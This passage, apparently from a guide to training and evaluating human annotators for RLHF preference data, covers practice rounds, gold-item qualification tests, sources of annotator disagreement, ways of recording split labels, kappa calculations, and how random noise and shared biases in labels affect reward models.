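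Each round contained about 115 labelled messages, so chance alone could move a kappa by roughly 0.12 in either direction. The dip in the second round and the small rise in the fourth may therefore mean nothing. The jump between the second and third rounds is probably real, but the figures do not show what caused it:

- The team revised the instructions between rounds and simplified the labelling procedure after the first. Better instructions might have helped untrained annotators just as much.
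- The later conversations may have been easier.
- Two people who keep discussing their disagreements learn each other's habits. They may come to agree without becoming more accurate.
- Teams tend to stop training after a good round and publish the projects in which agreement rose.

A control group that labelled the same conversations without the discussions would have dealt with most of these problems. People also improve just by retaking a test. In the study by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, raters got better at recalling events in a short film each time they saw it, whatever their training.

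In the main work, the two annotators' kappa was 0.64. By then both could see labels suggested by an AI system, which may have increased their agreement, so the figure is weak evidence that the effects of the training lasted.

Training in rounds is more informative when there are expert labels to compare against. *When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) describes how six doctoral students learned to find contradictions between two reviews of the same scientific paper and rate how serious they were. Two experts first labelled 75 pairs of reviews and settled their differences. The students then labelled 25 pairs each and went through their mistakes with the experts. They did two more rounds with new pairs. From the third round onwards, most students found the same evidence and gave the same rating as the experts in at least 70% of cases.

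This design measures accuracy as well as agreement, but without a control group it still can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of extra practice or improved guidelines. In the final dataset, kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.72 for strong contradictions and 0.47 for mild ones. Preference annotators are likely to have similar trouble agreeing on "slightly better" ratings. A trainer who sees this pattern can spend the next round on close pairs, since more practice on obvious ones would teach very little.

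Long training can also fail. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that after a full semester of classes, with homework and group discussion, trainee linguists still agreed too little for their labels to train a reliable classifier. A language model was consistently more accurate than the trainees, and about as good as a senior researcher when the team designed the task carefully. A team whose annotators stop improving should therefore check whether the categories are too vague or the work needs a specialist before scheduling more rounds of training.

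### Practice without feedback

Annotators get plenty of practice from paid work, but they rarely find out which labels were right. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied what people learn under these conditions. Their 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written conversations. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. They had an introductory lesson and a question session, but the trainers did not discuss any of the conversations with them.

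| Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per conversation | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Average certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |

The annotators became about 11% faster and more confident, but the small rise in agreement was not statistically significant. Agreement rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts (from 0.383 to 0.405) and stayed almost the same among the teachers, parents and teenagers. On average, only 65% of the techniques the annotators marked the first time appeared again the second time.

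Markiewicz and colleagues argue that the later labels were better. Annotators wrote fuller comments, and a language model scored 0.536 on a test after seeing 30 of the later examples, compared with 0.521 after seeing the earlier ones. But the test labels came from the same 25 people, so the model may have done better because the annotators had settled into habits, good or bad.

No correct labels existed for these conversations, so the annotators could have become more accurate without agreeing more. The study therefore doesn't contradict the 2017 finding that practice alone helps, but it shows that a team can't use speed or confidence as a sign of skill. An annotator who is faster and surer after 200 pairs may only have become used to making the same mistakes. A trainer will find those mistakes more easily by discussing a few labelled pairs each week.

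### The nearest trial on preference labels

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether training improves people's choices between two chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and collected their preference labels, but the labels compared routes through a simple game.

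In the game, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. One group learned to prefer the route with more points so far, while another learned to prefer the route that reflected better decisions, taking into account where the vehicle ended up.

These rules can conflict. Suppose one route goes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a score of −1, while another goes three moves straight towards it, for a score of −3. The detour is better under the first rule. But it adds six moves to the whole journey and gains only two coins, which lowers the total score by four points, so the direct route is better under the second rule.

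Both groups saw a detailed example and practised with feedback, while a control group learned only how the game worked. Each group had ten people, who labelled 50 pairs each. The trained groups' labels followed the rule they had learned significantly more closely than the control group's did. The researchers had also reworded the question to match each rule. In a separate experiment that changed only the question, the effect was smaller and was significant for only one rule, so the training probably accounted for most of the difference.

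Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained reward models on the labels. Labels from people who had learned to judge decisions led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's labels did, while labels from people who had learned to count points led to comparatively poor play. So even when training gets annotators to follow a rule faithfully, the developer can end up with worse data if the rule is bad.

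The training also carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned to count points still did so. Those who had learned to judge decisions followed their rule no more closely than the control group did, even though they agreed with it more than the point counters agreed with theirs. They reported more difficulty focusing, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Annotators who have practised only on family dilemmas may have similar trouble with legal questions or computer code, so a course should include each kind of pair they will label.

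This trial supports the idea that practice and feedback can change preference labels. But it was small, and the right answer in the game could be calculated, so it provides little evidence about how well people can learn to weigh honesty against comforting someone.

### Gold items and pass marks

After the practice rounds, most teams give annotators a qualification test made up of gold items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold item has a nearly certain answer and looks like an ordinary pair. If people would split evenly on an item, a wrong answer doesn't show whether an annotator was careless. If the item looks unusual, annotators may take care over it and rush everything else.

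They tested the second point with 90 online workers. The gold items were ordinary preference pairs with clear answers for some workers, and pairs containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option" for others. The researchers then compared workers who got every gold item right with those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger when the gold items were ordinary pairs, so these were better at identifying careful workers.

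Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to find such pairs. Their candidates are the pairs with the highest certainty, defined as |p − 1/2|, where p is the model's probability that people will prefer the first response. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. They suggest that experts then check the candidates. This step matters because a reward model that favours long answers will give some pairs a high certainty only because one response is longer.

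Pairs like these test attention better than judgement. A qualification test for difficult work also needs some hard pairs with a settled answer, such as the one about signing away the father's house. The designers should label these pairs independently and keep only the ones they agree on. The original dementia pair is unsuitable if two of seven designers would choose the other response, because the test would fail trainees for an opinion that some designers share.

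OpenAI used a soft pass mark of 75% for InstructGPT, while *Safe RLHF* required annotators to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. These numbers can't be compared directly, since 90% on easy pairs may take less skill than 75% on hard ones. A team can calibrate its own pass mark by giving the test to a few designers who did not write it. If they average 85%, a pass mark of 90% is too high.

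The length of the test matters as much as the pass mark. The table shows the chance of scoring at least 80%.

| Annotator's true accuracy | 20 gold items | 50 gold items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

On a 20-item test, almost a quarter of annotators who are right only 70% of the time will pass. If they can take three such tests, 56% will pass at least one (1 − 0.76³). Trainees who fail should therefore practise before they try again, and the second test should use new items.

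Gold items can also continue into paid work, with a bonus for annotators who do well on them. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of items, or up to a hundred. They warn that annotators adjust their effort to the test, because someone comfortably above the pass mark can do less and still get the bonus. In their mathematical model, the variance in who gets the bonus falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. In an ordinary statistical test, where people don't adjust their effort, it would shrink exponentially.

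### When selection looks like training

A qualification test can improve a dataset by screening out weaker annotators, even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose half of 100 candidates label 60% of pairs correctly and the other half label 90% correctly, for an average of 75%. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 80%, about three of the weaker candidates and 48 of the stronger ones will pass, and their average accuracy will be about 88%. If the candidates had also watched a training video, the team might mistakenly credit the video with the 13-point gain.

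Luck can also make annotators seem to get worse after they qualify. If every candidate is right 75% of the time, about 41% will pass this test, and those who pass will average 84% on it. Once paid work begins, they will average 75%. The team may conclude that they have become careless or forgotten their training, although their ability has not changed.

These effects are often impossible to separate in published projects. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators completed a tutorial with examples and then a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. The researchers checked the annotators' work after every batch, removed those who fell short and had other people redo about 360 responses. The tutorial, the quiz and the removals could each have improved the labels.

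*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a process closer to pure selection. Workers rated texts written by a language model, and the researchers kept the 56 who rarely disagreed with other workers, stayed within one point of a researcher's ratings and seemed to have read the instructions. Choosing people who already agree is cheap and quick, but it rejects others who might have learned the standard.

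The trial with physical therapists shows that an early test could reject many people who would do well after training. A kappa of 0.6 on the first videos would have been a reasonable pass mark, and 25 of the 36 therapists would have failed it. But the low scorers who took the training reached 0.72 after two sessions, about the same as the trained high scorers, who reached 0.71. A team that needs many annotators should use an early test to find out who needs practice, and choose which annotators to keep only after they have practised.

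## Labelling cases on which trained annotators still disagree

Annotators who have passed a qualification test still disagree about some pairs of responses. More practice fixes some of these disagreements, but not those that come from a vague prompt, a gap in the guidelines or a difference in values. So the team has to find out why annotators disagree before it corrects anyone, rewrites a rule or records the split.

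### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several people labelled each pair. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one had a strong preference. This happened on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

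| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to interpret an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
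| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

These shares are rough. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was only about 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. That is probably right, but a preference about length is seldom a deeply held value, so two annotators who like different lengths can both follow a rule such as "answer a simple question in a paragraph". For a team that teaches one standard, most disagreements in the table's largest category therefore come from gaps in the guidelines.

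The categories also describe how two responses differ, which doesn't always explain why annotators chose differently. In the dementia pair, the annotators who chose Response B may have misread the prompt, expected the lie to upset the father, or objected to lying on principle, but the pair would count as a disagreement about whether to comply in all three cases.

### Sorting a disagreement by its source

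A team can find the source by ruling out the simplest explanations first:

1. Have the same annotators label the pair again a week or more later, with the responses swapped and the pair mixed in with new ones. Don't tell them that anyone disagreed. If they now agree, someone probably slipped the first time or had no real opinion.
2. If they still disagree, ask what each of them assumed about the situation. Write versions of the prompt that settle the point, and have everyone label those. If they agree on each version, the original prompt lacked information.
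3. If they make the same assumptions, ask each of them to point to the guideline that decides the pair. If they choose different guidelines or read the same one differently, the guidelines are unclear.
4. If they agree on the facts and on what the guidelines say, but still choose different responses, they probably have different values.

In the dementia pair, one version of the prompt could add that the father settles down when he hears his wife is out, and another that he once got lost looking for her. If annotators who disagreed on the original prompt all choose A in the first version and B in the second, they share a standard and had only guessed differently about how the father would react. An annotator who chooses B in both may believe that a chatbot should never write a lie for someone to tell a confused man.

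| Source | What to do |
|---|---|
| Slip | Keep the corrected label. Talk to the annotator only if slips are frequent. |
| Missing information | Add the information to the prompt, or include a response that asks for it. Otherwise drop the pair. |
| Unclear guideline | The designers decide what the guideline means, reword it and test it on new pairs. |
| Different values | The designers decide if annotators are applying the designers' standard. Otherwise record the split. |

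Annotators' scores can change considerably when they label the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts, including 220 that had received very different scores. The paper describes no discussion or retraining in between, and the annotators were not told why these texts had been chosen. The two annotators' new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores.

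Regression to the mean is a likelier explanation for this than the annotators developing a shared standard without talking to each other. The researchers chose texts with conflicting scores, so they also chose many scores that were unusual for the person who gave them. Most of these flukes would not recur, so the two annotators returned to roughly their normal level of agreement, which was 0.63 across all 1,000 texts. The flukes still affected the comparison between each annotator's old and new scores. Some of the texts do seem hard, though, because a fourth annotator's scores correlated with the new scores at only about 0.4.

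Because of the same effect, if a team picks out disputed pairs, discusses them and has annotators relabel them, agreement will probably rise even if the discussion was useless. To measure what the discussion contributed, the team can leave a random half of the disputed pairs undiscussed and have annotators relabel those too.

In the Estonian project, annotators' confidence was barely correlated with disagreement (−0.09), so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the disputed texts.

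*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether it helps to match the remedy to the source of uncertainty in a group's ratings. Crowdworkers rated how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was by marking a range on the scale instead of a single point. The ranges made it possible to separate each person's own uncertainty, which the paper calls ambiguity, from disagreement between people. New workers then rated the same items with one of two remedies. Some saw extra context, such as the comment being replied to, and others saw guidelines that a separate group had written after discussing disputed items.

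Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous tenth of word pairs and 25.7% for the most ambiguous comments. The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed tenth of word pairs and 11.2% for the most disputed tenth of comments. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, but the wrong remedy produced no significant reduction, so matching the remedy to the problem probably mattered. When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, average disagreement rose slightly, perhaps because more context gave people more to disagree about, but the increase did not meet their threshold for significance.

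The guidelines from the discussions were not always clear, either. One was that condescending comments are likely to be toxic, which leaves the next annotator to decide what counts as condescending. Designers should therefore edit any rule that annotators propose.

### When discussion finds a better answer

Discussion can greatly improve accuracy when a question has a right answer. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers who had given different answers and had them argue in a chat window. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are more complicated than they sound. For example, workers may conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city.

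| Task and method | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Where a person lived; discussion | +16.7 points |
| Where a person lived; reading one opposing argument | +6.8 points |
| Word puzzle with many possible answers; discussion | 66.7% → 98.8% |

The word puzzle result comes from only 12 workers and has no comparison group, but second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain a gain of 32 points.

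Chen and colleagues had prepared the workers to argue well. In the first task, workers had to pass a test on the rules and practise choosing the best justification from a list, with feedback on faults such as citing the wrong rule. Each rule had a short name that was easy to mention in chat. When workers changed their answers in this task, it was usually because an argument had convinced them (79%) and sometimes because they had learned something about the rules (18%).

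The benefit did not clearly carry over to new questions. Workers who had held discussions scored 73.9% when they later worked alone, compared with 66.7% for workers who had neither discussed nor read an argument, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Discussion also took nearly four minutes of worker time per case, while reading an opposing argument took about 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer who needs ordinary training data may do better to buy more labels and save discussion for difficult test questions and high-stakes decisions. In preference labelling, that would mean using discussion mainly for gold items and worked dilemmas.

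Many preference pairs have no right answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared the task about where people lived with a more subjective one, deciding whether a text was sarcastic. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed a case in two rounds. Each member then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Discussion could again improve accuracy, but whether a group settled a case depended on the task, how far and why its members had disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it.

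### When discussion only produces conformity

When people have no firm standard to appeal to, discussion can lead members of a group to agree with each other but not with other groups. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report this pattern in grant reviewing, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so an applicant's score depended on which panel read the application. The more time panels spent discussing how to score, the closer their members' scores became.

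Other research on grant review has similar findings. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion changes whether a proposal would receive funding in only 10–13% of cases.

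Discussion also did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people judged scientific claims after reading a debate between two AI debaters. Some then discussed the claim in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. When the researchers instead combined people's separate judgements by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, so voting was about as accurate as discussion and took less time.

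Carro and colleagues observed conformity more closely among AI judges. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell. Judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer, and discussion improved accuracy. The researchers planted the judges' initial beliefs, so these results may not carry over to people, but they are a reason to include annotators with different backgrounds in a discussion.

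People can also overestimate how much they agree. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026), groups of students rated pictures of skin lesions as showing no hair, some hair or a lot. About 69% of the 43 students who answered a survey agreed at least mildly that their group's labels were consistent, but the average kappa across 23 groups was only 0.62, with individual groups ranging from 0.27 to 0.82. Some students reported consensus even though their groups had calculated kappa themselves.

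Raumanns and colleagues call this a "consensus illusion", though part of the gap may come from what people mean by "consistent". If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.62 means two students gave the same label 77% of the time, which many people would call consistent. A trainer should still measure agreement instead of asking a group whether it agrees.

The students most often suggested making labels more consistent, for example with clearer guidelines or reference pictures. Raumanns and colleagues took this as a sign that many had not accepted that disagreement is informative. But the suggestion was reasonable, because how much hair counts as "a lot" is not a question of values, and a few reference pictures would probably settle most cases.

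The difference between Cicero and the grant panels suggests that a discussion is worth holding when people can show each other their mistakes. Cicero's workers could point to a rule that an answer broke or a clue it didn't fit. Annotators can do the same if one of them thinks that "the user" in the guidelines means the father. But if they disagree about whether a chatbot should ever help someone deceive him, they have no such mistake to point to, and the most confident speaker may win the argument.

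To reduce conformity, annotators should write down their labels and reasons before they discuss a pair, then choose a final label in private, with "irresolvable" as an option. They should earn the same whether or not they agree. Schaekermann and colleagues gave people with few disputed cases other work, so nobody could finish early by agreeing with everyone. The team can also give some pairs to two separate groups. If one group settles on A and the other on B, each consensus depended more on the group than on the pair.

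### Recording a lasting split

Suppose ten annotators have applied all of these steps to the dementia pair, and six still prefer Response A while four prefer Response B. The team can record this split in several ways, and the reward model learns something different from each. In the table, the gap is the score of Response A minus the score of Response B.

| Method | What the dataset contains | Gap that fits the labels best |
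|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for A | As large as possible |
| Tie | Half a vote for each | 0 |
| Full distribution | Six labels for A and four for B | 0.41 |
| Separate labels by group | Carers: 4 to 1 for A. Others: 3 to 2 for B. | Carers: 1.39. Others: −0.41. |

With a **majority vote**, the dataset looks the same as if all ten annotators had chosen A. The penalty keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so this pair sets no limit on the gap. At a gap of 2, the reward model would predict that 88% of people prefer A, and the penalty would be only 0.13.

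**Tie.** This label suits a pair whose outcome nobody cares much about, but it discards the small majority for A and makes strong disagreement look like indifference.

When the reward model is trained on the full distribution of votes, the best gap is the natural logarithm of 6/4, or 0.41, at which the model predicts that 60% of people prefer A. A gap of 2 would now bring an average penalty of 0.93, so the four votes for B keep the model from scoring A far above B. However, the average penalty is only slightly lower at the best gap (0.67) than when the scores are equal (0.69), so this pair has little influence on training.

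**Separate labels for each group.** The disagreement may be partly between groups. In the table, the five annotators who are carers mostly prefer the lie, while the other five lean slightly against it. A developer could train a reward model for each group, but would then have to decide which one to use when the daughter writes. With only five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Separate labels make sense only with many more annotators and a good reason to expect the groups to differ.

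Reward models score responses further apart than the full distribution of labels would suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined labels to predict ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed and by 1.22 when they diverged. Models trained on every annotator's label also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pair. One likely reason is that a reward model learns general patterns instead of memorising each pair. If annotators usually prefer responses that do what the user asked, the model will strongly favour Response A, and four votes for B will have little effect on its scores.

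Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts an average reward for each response and how much people's opinions of it vary. Suppose A's reward minus B's follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 60% of people would then prefer A if they had to choose. An average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would also give 60%, and an ordinary reward model would treat the two cases alike. But under the researchers' definitions, 31% of people in the first case strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B. In the second, 98% would call the pair a tie.

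Given one MultiPref pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, this model would pick out the disputed pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary model and 50% for guessing. It predicted which response annotators preferred as well as the ordinary model did. It is useful for flagging pairs that need a closer look, but too unreliable to replace a second annotator.

Collecting ten labels for every pair would be expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response. With the same total number of labels, training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave better results than training on 5,000 pairs with ten each. But they used a different training method for each dataset, and the labels came from an AI model playing various personas, so the comparison is only suggestive.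 A sensible plan is to buy one label for most pairs and several for those that a reviewer or a model flags as contested.

### One standard or many views

Supporters of a single standard argue that a chatbot has to behave predictably. A company may decide that its model should refuse a request if anyone thinks complying would be unsafe. The model should then refuse even when annotators vote 6 to 4 in favour of complying, so treating the majority as correct can undermine the company's standard. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 prompts in a public benchmark that their model rated most divisive, and 21 of them involved a choice between complying and refusing. In all 21, the benchmark's AI judge preferred the response that complied, so a deliberately cautious model would have lost points for following its rules.

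Critics reply that a single label misrepresents what people think. Li and colleagues argue that training on majority labels "erases minority viewpoints by construction". They also show that a judge who always names a winner is less accurate about a divided population than one who reports the split. If people split 6 to 4 in favour of A, predicting 60% for A gives an average Brier score of 0.48, while predicting 100% gives 0.80 (lower is better). Raumanns and colleagues cite research in which keeping disagreements in the data improved a model's performance. They also cite calls for researchers to publish every annotator's label.

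Both arguments are sound, but the first applies when annotators stand in for the designers and the second when the labels are supposed to represent public opinion. In either case, the team should save every label so that it can calculate a majority later without losing the individual votes.

Saving the split does not guarantee that the minority will affect the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to write A or B, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring response more likely, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting point limits this, so the chatbot won't necessarily settle at writing A 60% of the time. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best strategy is to write A with odds of e^(0.41/0.1), or about 60 to 1. Users would then rarely see B, even though the dataset and the reward model still reflect the four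 dissenting votes.

A better response can sometimes avoid the choice. A writer could add a Response C that gives the daughter both the line about the shops and the question about how her parents met, mentions that the lie might send her father out looking for his wife, and lets her decide what to tell him. If nine of the ten annotators prefer C to both of the others, the developer can train on those labels.

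## Measuring whether the training improved the labels

After the course, the team needs to find out whether it improved the annotators' labels. The easiest check is to compare agreement between annotators before and after the course, though a course can raise agreement without making any label more accurate. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), agreement has long been the standard sign of a good dataset.

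### When the measures move apart

Imagine three teams whose annotators all label 80% of pairs correctly:

- In the careless team, everyone makes random slips.
- In the stubborn team, each annotator has fixed habits and repeats the same mistakes, but one person's habits have nothing to do with another's.
- In the misled team, a trainer has taught everyone that the rule against misleading the user also protects the people the user talks to. They all reject harmless white lies, so they all get the same 20% of pairs wrong.

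| Team | Agreement | Test-retest consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Stubborn | 68% | 100% | 80% |
| Misled | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The 68% is 0.8² + 0.2², because two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong.

A manager who saw only agreement and consistency would pick the misled team. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to measure height with bathroom scales and gets repeated readings that match closely but measure weight.

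Test-retest consistency is worth measuring, although *Consistency is Key* notes that researchers rarely report it. A trainer can use it to tell whether annotators disagree because they are careless, and need more time per pair, or because they have stubborn habits, and need a shared standard.

Good training can also lower agreement. If all the annotators used to pick the longer response, they agreed on every pair. Once half of them start checking facts, they will disagree with the other half, even though accuracy has gone up.

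To measure accuracy, the team needs a standard from outside the group of annotators, such as the designers' labels or verified facts. Contested cases belong in a separate analysis, and accuracy tests do not suit surveys of annotators' own views.

### Calculating kappa

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 pairs.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
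| Ana chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.75. If they chose A as often as they do now but at random, both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and

kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49 = 0.49

Ana and Ben achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 100 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66, so a rise to 0.60 after a course might be luck. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) considers reporting such a range essential.

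Kappa also depends on how the team records the labels. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs, each with one response that complies with the request and one that refuses. Both annotators prefer the compliant response on 85 pairs and the refusal on 5, and they disagree on the other 10, five in each direction. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. James explains that this "kappa paradox" led to alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.88 for the same labels. If the team instead records whether each annotator chose the first or second response on the screen, and the order is random, chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is about 0.80.

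All of these figures are correct, but a team that switched from one to another between tests could report an improvement when the labels had not improved. It should choose one measure and one way of recording labels before the course starts. Weighted kappa suits a scale of preference strength because it counts near misses as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is useful when annotators have not all labelled the same pairs.

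### What 73% agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement can give a rough estimate of accuracy if the team is willing to make some assumptions. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If p is the accuracy of each of two annotators, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.68) / 2 ≈ 0.84

Each annotator would then be right about 84% of the time. This result requires that:

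- every pair has one right answer, with no ties
- both annotators are equally accurate
- they are as likely to make a mistake on one pair as on any other
- their mistakes are independent
- they are right more often than wrong, since an accuracy of 16% would also produce 73% agreement.

Real pairs vary in difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts bring more disagreement. Suppose all annotators correctly label the easy 46% of pairs and guess at random on the other 54%. Agreement is 0.46 + 0.27 = 73%, as before, but accuracy is also 73% instead of 84%. Shared mistakes can lower accuracy further without reducing agreement. The 84% figure is therefore usually optimistic. It is suitable for rough planning but doesn't prove that a team's annotators are good.

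### What random errors do to a reward model

If annotators are right 84% of the time, 16% of their labels are wrong. Suppose 90% of careful people would prefer Response A to Response B, and 16% of the labels then flip at random. The share of labels for A becomes

0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.77

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits a 90% preference is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The gap that fits 77% is 1.22, so the reward model scores a clear preference as a moderate one. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels.

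Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by flipping 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets. Reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy when trained on these labels, and their probabilities moved towards 50%, as the arithmetic predicts. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves 55%, which is barely better than guessing, so the paper's description of the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise is too generous at the lower end of that range.

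Labelling errors also make the finished AI model worse. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model directly on preference labels with known error rates, without a separate reward model. A much larger model supplied the correct labels and judged how often the trained model's outputs beat those of the original. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20–30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time.

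Training annotators may therefore help most when their labels are very poor to begin with. Cutting the error rate from 45% to 35% could improve the model far more than cutting it from 20% to 10%.

Collecting more labels also compensates for random errors, so a course can be valued by how many extra labels it replaces. When people are almost evenly split on a pair, the number of labels needed to detect which response they prefer is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the annotators' accuracy. This expression equals 6.25 at 70% accuracy and 3.19 at 78%. For such pairs, a course that raises accuracy from 70% to 78% therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of labels.

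### Why shared bias is worse

Now suppose that 60% of careful people would prefer the shorter of two responses. The table compares two kinds of error, each of which makes 15% of the labels wrong. In the first, labels flip at random. In the second, annotators share a habit, and those who would have preferred the shorter response choose the longer one a quarter of the time because it looks more thorough.

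| Labels | Share for the shorter response | Score of the shorter response minus the longer |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 0.41 |
| 15% flipped at random | 57% | 0.28 |
| Shared habit of favouring length | 45% | −0.20 |

The habit reverses the result, and the reward model may then favour longer responses on prompts that nobody labelled. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about annotators who share working conditions and see similar material. A shared shift from 50% to 53% is small for one pair but matters if it always favours the same wording.

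A very small number of labels can create such a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing lists from a dataset and added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When the added pairs equalled 0.7% of the dataset, no more than about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Training a chatbot with the biased reward models made it use these formats more.

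This was close to a worst case, because the dataset had no other pairs with lists that could have taught the model the opposite. Still, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that ordinary RLHF also magnifies small patterns in its training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that this happens with length. It also reports that correcting for length afterwards can lower accuracy and more than double failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Preventing the habit during training avoids that trade-off.

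Some consistent errors are fairly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models averaged 0.843 on a standard benchmark when trained on clean labels and 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random. When the strength ratings were shifted systematically instead, the average ranged from 0.808 to 0.846. Such a shift probably does little damage because it doesn't depend on a feature of the text, such as length, that a reward model could learn to reward.

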